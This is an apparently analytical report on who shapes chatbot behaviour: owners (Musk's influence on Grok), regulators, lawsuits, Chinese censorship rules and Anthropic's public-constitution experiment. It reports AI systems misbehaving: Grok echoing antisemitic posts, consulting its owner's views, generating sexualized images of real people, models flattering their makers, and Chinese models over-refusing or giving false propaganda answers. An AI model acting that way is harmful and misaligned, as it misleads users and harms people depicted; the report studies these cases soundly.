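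The published evidence therefore fits the second view better for the text of OpenAI's Spec, but how much power its writers have remains uncertain. GovAI distinguishes evidence of how models behave from evidence of the processes that developers follow, and finds significant gaps in both. Dated drafts would do the most to reduce this uncertainty, if outsiders could compare their dates with those of training decisions and see which proposals the reviewers rejected.

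The case that writers have power is stronger at Anthropic, where five named people wrote most of the constitution that the company uses in training. But two of them, Olah and Kaplan, are also co-founders. If either changed a sentence in the constitution, an outsider could not easily tell whether he got his way as a writer or as one of the company's leaders.

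## Owners and executives

Owners and chief executives can change a model's behavior without writing any of its rules. They can approve a release, reject a safety proposal or complain until their staff change something. They usually do this in private, but Elon Musk, who controls xAI, complains publicly on X about its chatbot Grok. xAI has also published system prompts for Grok since May 2025, so outsiders can often date his complaints, the prompt edits and Grok's new answers.

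### From February to July 2025

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI reversed the edit. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said Musk was not involved and blamed an employee who "thought it would help."

Early on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For a few hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said the edit was unauthorized and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not say who made it. Musk often shared similar claims, as Platformer's *Great Replacement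 Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out, but that is only evidence that he agreed with the edit. xAI then published its prompts on GitHub and promised to stop employees from changing them without review.

In June, an X user criticized Grok for writing that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On June 21, he asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke does not exist and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear which replies, if any, xAI used.

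| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| July 6 or 7 | xAI tells Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A code update brings old instructions back into use |
| July 8 | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI pauses its replies |
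| July 9 | xAI launches a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 11 | xAI tells Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| July 15 | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect answers |

### What caused the antisemitic posts

xAI blamed old instructions for Grok's behavior, though many people blamed the line about political incorrectness that the company had added only a day or two earlier. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. Staff ran experiments to find the wording responsible and settled on three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in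 the same thread.

The timing fits this explanation. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would have ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on July 8, when the Grok account began to disown its earlier posts. Willison (2025) found in *Grok* that the line about political incorrectness was also in Grok 4's prompt on July 11. It apparently did not have the same result there, although Grok 4 was a different model.

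Outsiders cannot check xAI's experiments, and at least one of the lines it blamed had never appeared in its published prompts, according to Willison. The published prompts are therefore an incomplete record of what xAI told Grok. Willison also quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the instructions triggered the posts, but Grok's training had made it unusually easy to push in that direction.

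There is no evidence that Musk wanted any of this. On July 9, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". If his complaints had led staff to loosen the instructions, he would have influenced the result without agreeing with it, as the staff who designed ChatGPT's Nerdy reward did.

### Old prompts and the same 41 questions

In September 2025, the New York Times published an analysis called "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They used the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date.

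If the reporters used the same snapshot throughout, differences between the versions came from the prompts or from chance. The analysis would then test the edits better than answers saved from X, where xAI might have changed the model as well as the prompts. But it cannot show the effects of new training or of instructions that xAI never published.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

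The overall count is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the smallest majority that fits the description, the result would be like getting at least 21 heads in 35 coin tosses, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The division by subject and the effects of xAI's reversal are harder to attribute to chance. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI undid this shift within days. Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite" with the July 8 prompt, but with the July 11 prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

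The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If both versions used the same model, the slant of the version on X came from the instructions. The comparison also counts against the theory that Grok simply learned its politics from X posts in its training data, because the business version would have learned them too.

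The Decoder concludes that the slant was "the result of deliberate editorial choices". xAI chose to write the instructions, but the test cannot show whether the company intended each shift in the answers or who asked for the edits.

### How much of this was Musk

The best single piece of evidence for Musk's influence is a change in Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok first answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Many people at xAI and on X might have wanted more conservative answers, but very few would have asked for this specific one. However, this is only one question, and Grok's answer to the same question can vary between attempts.

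The evidence on the July instructions is more mixed. The new prompt's distrust of the media closely matched Musk's complaint in June. But *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that an update two months earlier had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The June complaint cannot have caused that earlier warning. Quiroz-Gutierrez also considered it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

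xAI would quite possibly have written the July instructions even if Musk had kept quiet in June, since his staff already knew his politics and the company was selling Grok as an alternative to chatbots that he considered left-leaning. It seems much less likely that xAI would have written them under an owner with different politics. The February edit shows how an owner's wishes could matter even without a request. Even if Babuschkin was right that Musk had no part in it, the employee was protecting the reputation of the company's owner and would have had little reason to do the same for a stranger.

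Users also had some part in this. An X user objected to the answer about right-wing violence before Musk did, and Musk might not have seen the answer otherwise. With the May 16 prompt, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July 6 prompt, it named the left. Other users presumably wanted the opposite, so Musk's attention probably decided which complaint xAI acted on.

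The leftward movement on social questions suggests that neither Musk nor his staff could steer Grok precisely with a prompt. An instruction to be politically incorrect does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's answer depends on its training. xAI could write an instruction for each question, but it would need thousands of them. Changing the weights can have broader effects, and Timoneda's later finding that a new Grok release no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion is consistent with such a change. Alternatively, xAI may not have tried to change those answers in July 2025, although Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke".

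### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Soon after xAI launched Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Willison also got Grok 4 to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk.

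Small differences in the question changed Grok 4's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it exceeded the one-word limit and compared the arguments on both sides. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". The news agency AFP found that Grok 4 cited Musk on only some questions. When asked about New York's mayoral election, it wrote that his latest posts didn't mention the race, then warned that one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision".

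xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but knew which company had built it, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. On July 13, it added a note to the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later, it announced a new instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

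Experiments on other models make this explanation plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) added one line to the system prompt that gave a model either its true identity or a competitor's. The models consistently preferred the company that matched the identity in the prompt, even when both the model and the company were fictional. They also preferred that company's chief executive, though the executives' fame affected the results too. Researchers could run a similar test on Grok 4 by telling it that another company had built it and counting how often it still searched for Musk.

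Training that rewarded answers Musk would like could also have produced Grok's habit of searching for his posts, and this training would not be visible in the prompts. Whatever the cause, Musk's ordinary posts became an input to Grok's answers. A few screenshots show that the searches happened, but not how often they changed the answer. To measure that, a researcher would have to ask the same questions many times with and without access to the posts.

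### Musk's candidates

On October 21, 2026, the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US elections. It used the API with web search turned on, asked about each election three times and told the models not to avoid choosing. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a report from Taiwan, gives the counts:

| Answers | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
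| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidate | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. Grok's choices agree with Musk's politics, but GPT favored Democrats even more heavily than Grok favored Republicans, so a lopsided result is not by itself evidence of an owner's instructions. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. Its choices may therefore have depended on what it found online, but listing the candidates could also explain the refusals. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some Grok requests. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the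 question.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of Republicans and Democrats on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average, while Democrats' biographies hardly differed.

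For politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos also compared the shift with a score for how conservatively they had voted, which runs from about −1 to 1:

shift ≈ 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A politician at −0.3 would barely move, and one at +0.3 would move 0.135 to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' existing positions instead of favoring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. That does not fully explain why even a politician with a score of zero moves 0.067 to the right. But zero on this scale is not necessarily neutral, and the classifier cannot always distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's views.

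If xAI were serving Musk's interests directly, it might give extra help to Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent money. The 27 Republicans in races where the PAC spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 (95 percent confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072) rules out a large bonus for the races Musk paid to influence, but not a small one. The comparison doesn't show whether his general politics affected how xAI built Grokipedia.

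### Executives at other companies

Musk is unusually easy to study because he complains in public, but that doesn't mean he intervenes more than other executives. The documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta record proposals that Mark Zuckerberg turned down, so they are better evidence of who made a decision than anything Musk has posted. But they don't include dated prompts or stored answers, so they show less about how much the chatbots' behavior changed.

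During 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of less flattery, more warmth and faster answers, and a change in the same direction followed each time. OpenAI says users wanted these changes too, so Altman may have decided on all three, or he may only have announced what his staff would have done anyway. The answer about fertility rates was different because the owner wanted something that hardly anyone else had requested.

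A model's favoritism toward its maker is not good evidence that an executive intervened. In *Corporate Loyalty*, the models that played down their makers' controversies came from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. In one extreme case, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about the searches for Musk's opinions, advised "No changes needed" in the reader's dealings with xAI, and praised the company's transparency. The study found no such favoritism in Meta's models, even though Zuckerberg's interventions are among the best documented.

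## Regulators, legislators and courts

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can tell the people who build their chatbots what to change, but a regulator or judge usually has to go through the company. The company then decides how to change the model, or whether to change something else instead. Public authorities have four main ways to pressure companies.

Authorities can order a company to do something, or stop doing it, by a certain date. The company can often comply by adding a filter, so an order can take effect within days, sometimes only in the country that issued it. Authorities can also prepare a rule, and a company that expects one may change its model before the rule takes effect.

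In a lawsuit, a plaintiff asks a court to order compensation for past harm or to forbid certain conduct. The company being sued may act long before a judgment, to prevent further claims or make a better impression on a jury. Lawsuits can also expose internal documents, as New Mexico's case against Meta did. Finally, an authority can take a model off the market, which changes which models people can use but does not change its weights.

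### Teenagers and users in distress

Press reports about chatbots harming their users increased sharply in the summer of 2025, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Many described chatbots encouraging people's delusions. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and drawn him away from his family.

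| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over her son's death |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces a bill on companion chatbots |
| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI says it is working on better ways to detect distress |
| August 25 | 44 state attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| August 26 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
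| September 5 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about safety |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect minors |
| October 3 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 Instant |
| October 13 | California's governor signs the companion-chatbot bill |
| October 27 | OpenAI expands the Model Spec's guidance on mental health |
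| October 29 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for minors |
| December 18 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 to the Spec |
| January 1, 2026 | California's law takes effect |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI clarifies the Spec's guidance on teenagers |

For the October 3 update, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. The company then tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an automated grader rated 91 percent of the model's answers as meeting the company's standard, compared with 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues' API results had also improved sharply between August and October. The model's behavior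 very probably changed, but it is much harder to say who caused the change.

The governor had not yet signed California's law, but OpenAI could have been preparing for it, since the bill had been public for eight months and the legislature had passed it in September. However, the law requires companies to have a procedure that keeps their chatbots from producing content about suicide and refers users at risk to crisis services. OpenAI could have met that requirement with a filter and a standard message, without retraining its main model.

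OpenAI began this work before the Raine lawsuit. On August 4, it admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency, and said that it was consulting physicians. The lawsuit may still have made the work faster or more ambitious. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a long account of its plans, including an update to GPT-5 that would calm people by grounding them in reality. OpenAI said that recent cases had persuaded it to share more. This is good evidence that the cases affected OpenAI's announcements, but weaker evidence that they affected how it trained its models.

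The Federal Trade Commission had only asked for information three weeks before the update. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage because they could object to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. They let the plan go ahead on October 28, on conditions that included giving a safety committee the power to halt a model's release. Those conditions may affect future models, but there is no public evidence that either official asked for a particular change in ChatGPT's answers.

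OpenAI credits mental-health experts with guiding the October 3 update. Their advice probably explains the content of the new answers better than their timing. Clinicians can tell the company how to respond to someone in a manic episode, but reporters and plaintiffs give it an urgent reason to ask, so both groups could have had a large influence on the update.

The Spec revision of October 27 allows a rough test of which critics influenced OpenAI, because their complaints differed somewhat. The Raines' lawsuit was about suicide and isolation, while much of the press coverage was about delusions. OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, which fits the coverage. It also added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, at the Root level, the highest, which fits the lawsuit. The revision fits California's law less closely. The law requires regular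 reminders to minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and OpenAI's release note includes nothing similar. Even a close fit doesn't show that the critics caused the changes, because OpenAI's own clinicians could have raised all the same concerns.

In December, OpenAI told its models to refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17, and to encourage those at risk to involve a parent or another trusted adult. About a week earlier, dozens of attorneys general had written to AI companies about harmful answers, but that left little time to draft and approve a new section. California's law, due to take effect two weeks later, was a more plausible influence, although OpenAI had already announced separate rules for teenagers in September and the new principles apply far beyond California. In a post about the principles, OpenAI said it had shown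 a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. The release note for August 2026 does not connect the clearer guidance on teenagers' relationships with AI to any law, lawsuit or expert.

Character.AI was more open about its reasons. On October 29 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, citing news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It did not cite the lawsuits against it, but a company being sued has an obvious reason not to. California's law did not require such a ban. Two US senators had proposed a national ban the day before, too late to have prompted the decision, though the company could have anticipated the proposal.

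After lawsuits, Character.AI gave minors a separate, more cautious model in December 2024, which changed the answers they received. In 2025 it restricted availability, first limiting minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then removing the feature for them by November 25. An auditor who compared answers could have detected the change of model but not the later removal of chat, because no open-ended answers to minors were left to compare.

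### Grok's image edits

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Over nine days, Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). Many users had asked Grok to undress women or children in real photographs. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

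The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted men and children and put the figure at 65 percent. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. The sampling error for a count of 101 is about 20 percent in either direction, so the total was probably between 18,000 and 28,000 if the group classified the images correctly.

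| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing about the images |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to preserve its documents about Grok; X limits image creation through Grok's account to paying users |
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| January 11 or 12 | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens an investigation |
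| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces wider restrictions |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The January 8 limit changed who could make the images, but not necessarily what Grok would do for those users. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that verified users accounted for 22 percent of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterward. The research group complained that X had "monetized the restriction".

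Grok's behavior seems to have changed too. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that in the last week of December, about half of the images in a sample of 20,000 showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, fewer than 10 percent did. The loss of non-paying users could explain this drop by itself only if such images had always made up less than 10 percent of paying users' images and more than 60 percent of everyone else's. That is unlikely, so Grok had probably started to refuse more requests. Most of the drop must have happened on or before the day X announced its wider restrictions, so an event study starting from the announcement would have missed it.

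Those restrictions had two parts, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X imposed a worldwide block on edits that showed real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they are illegal. The second restriction follows national borders so closely that the law is almost certainly the reason for it.

Victims, the press, two governments that had blocked Grok and others that were investigating it all wanted X to act, and pressure from any one of them might have been enough to cause the worldwide restriction. X also had a reason to resist, because its head of product had just announced record engagement. The restriction applied in the United States even though Grok had been operating there with "limited government intervention", according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). If foreign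 regulators caused it, American users cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which continued to make sexual images in private.

Nine Reuters reporters also tested Grok after X had announced its restrictions. They asked for sexualized images of people and often warned that the subjects were vulnerable or had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82 percent), and five days later with 29 of 43 (67 percent), according to Malwarebytes. The drop could easily be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. Grok thus still allowed much that its competitors blocked, although its public account was producing far fewer sexualized images than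 before, according to the Irish Examiner's copy of the Reuters story. The test does not measure the effect of the restrictions, because Reuters had no results from before them.

In June 2026, Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). When Ofcom opened its investigation, Indonesia Tribune reported that it could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Nine months later, Ofcom was still issuing updates on the investigation. Any influence Ofcom had on the January restrictions therefore came from the threat of a penalty.

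### China's content rules

China's rules for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require the services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

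*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how four Chinese models and five others answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations per language. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The other five models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

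All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models. If Chinese models refused more only because they learned from text that China had already censored, the language of the question should have mattered a great deal. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. It should have appeared there too if Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable.

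ChatGLM allows a rough before-and-after comparison because Pan and Xu tested a version released before the 2023 rules. It refused far less often than the three later Chinese models, but it is only one model, and it came from an academic project that may have had less reason to censor. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Having thousands of answers per model doesn't solve this problem, because the study still compares only four models with five.

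A second study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), controls for some of the differences between models by varying the request. It gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also objected more to requests that would help people organize than to requests that only expressed an opinion, even when people were organizing peacefully in support of the government. General caution alone would not explain this pattern. It matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together.

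However, Liu and colleagues found that the models, unlike the older censorship, also refused some criticism that posed little risk of protest. The researchers suggest that a company may make its models refuse too much because it risks punishment only if they refuse too little. If so, the rules change the models' behavior more than the government needs or perhaps wants.

Companies enforce the rules both inside and outside the model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the published weights of DeepSeek's R1 and found that the censorship persisted without DeepSeek's own service. They collected about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7 percent of these prompts and gave a standard answer favorable to China to the other 97.3 percent, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

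DeepSeek's hosted chatbot had further filters around the model. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese services in March 2025. They sent each query in English, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese, repeated each test five times, and intercepted the traffic between their own computers and the services. Every service except Baidu's consistently blocked certain queries on arrival. Output filters were less consistent, and sometimes removed an answer after nearly all of it had reached the user's computer. The model had produced the text in those cases, so another part of the deployed system must have removed it.

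An outsider can sometimes find such a filter by sending the same requests to the model through a different service. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions as "high risk" when researchers used its maker's own API, but answered all 20 when they went through an intermediary that used the same company's servers. Most refusals by Chinese models in this test occurred when the documents supplied with a question mentioned Chinese political leaders. Three DeepSeek models refused questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

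In a report on its enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator also wrote that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. The regulator has reason to exaggerate its success, but its report, the text of the rules, the approval required before launch and the models' particular sensitivity to China together make it very likely that the government changed the models' behavior. It is still unknown how much of the gap in refusal rates the government caused.

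China may also influence foreign models that it does not regulate. Two audits in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The study attributes this to state-controlled media in the models' training data. A government could influence models this way without contacting the companies that make them.

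### Privacy policies after bans and orders

For most other countries, researchers have a better record of what companies wrote after a regulator acted than of how the companies' models behaved. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 AI companies in five countries. They compared each version with the next, classified 3,463 changes and set them beside a timeline of 18 product releases and regulatory actions.

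Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over alleged breaches of European privacy law. One month later, OpenAI expanded its privacy policy to explain its legal basis for using personal data, how it trained models on that data, and its approach to children's consent. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and nearly three months later xAI added a section on Europe to its own policy. Companies usually changed their policies when they released a product, but took longer to respond to a regulator.

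By contrast, the policies of US companies changed little around the time of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's broad October 2023 order on AI. Tao and colleagues point out that the order was mostly addressed to federal agencies, so this is not evidence that companies ignore the US government. Regulators seem to have had more effect when they acted against a particular company.

The researchers describe these matches in timing as correlations. There were only 18 events, and companies revise their policies several times a year, so some revisions will follow an event by chance. The Italian case is more convincing because the new passages covered the same subjects as the ban.

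These documents show what companies tell users, and a company could rewrite its policy without changing its model's answers. They can still affect behavior indirectly. After the ban, OpenAI also published instructions for users who did not want it to train on their conversations, which could affect whose words a later model learns from. The effect may be small, since only 7 percent of the 211 chatbot users in a survey cited by Tao and colleagues had opted out of training.

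### Keeping a model off the market

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). The EU had adopted the underlying law, the AI Act, two years earlier, so companies had plenty of time to adapt before the Commission could punish them. Comparing their models from July and September 2026 would therefore be a poor way to measure the law's effect.

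The US government has already kept models from users. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers who switched to an older Claude model in those weeks may have noticed different answers even though no model's weights had changed. Checking whether Anthropic altered the withdrawn models before they returned would require answers saved before June 12. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so users outside the first group had to keep using an older model for longer.

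## Public consultations

Governments can fine an AI company or keep its model off the market. The public usually gets a say in a model's rules only when the company asks, and the company decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how their models should behave. Both companies adopted some of what they heard, but how much this changed a deployed system is much less certain.

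### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that tests ways for the public to guide AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in trials without this requirement had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The sample therefore left out people who knew little about AI, although the models may affect them too.

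Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Participants did not see examples of how a model would behave under a rule, and they could not discuss the rules with each other.

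Participants submitted 1,127 statements. According to Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which to remove. It cut the list to 275 by removing duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, including one that would have barred people with criminal records from using AI.

The researchers then looked for statements that different kinds of people supported. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

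score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 98 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller group agree with a rule. About 85 percent of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so the rule would fail. The method protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but also lets that minority block rules that most people want. Participants had no part in choosing the method.

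The researchers, not the participants, chose the cutoff. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar enough for the usual training method to work. Fewer than half of the 275 statements scored high enough. The excluded statements included one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

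About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

### Two models, two constitutions

Unlike most consultations, this one included a comparison that indicates what would have happened without it. The researchers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and number of training steps, so only the constitution behind the AI feedback differed.

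| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which come from chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A gap of 22 points is small, and means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

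The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small.

Some individual answers also differed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the scientific evidence, while the other refused to answer. The researchers wrote the questions to bring out differences between the two constitutions, so the examples show what kinds of change are possible but not how common they are.

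The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could account for part of the difference in bias. They used the same random seeds, but this does not rule out chance, because different feedback changes the course of training from the start. When Han trained three Korean models on the same short answers, their scores for social bias moved in opposite directions. Repeating the public experiment with several seeds would have shown how much of the result came from the constitution.

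Another weakness was that the researchers used Anthropic's existing training questions for both models. They later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those questions. For example, if no training question bears on accessibility for disabled people, a principle about it will have little effect. The experiment may therefore have underestimated how much the public's principles could change a model's behavior.

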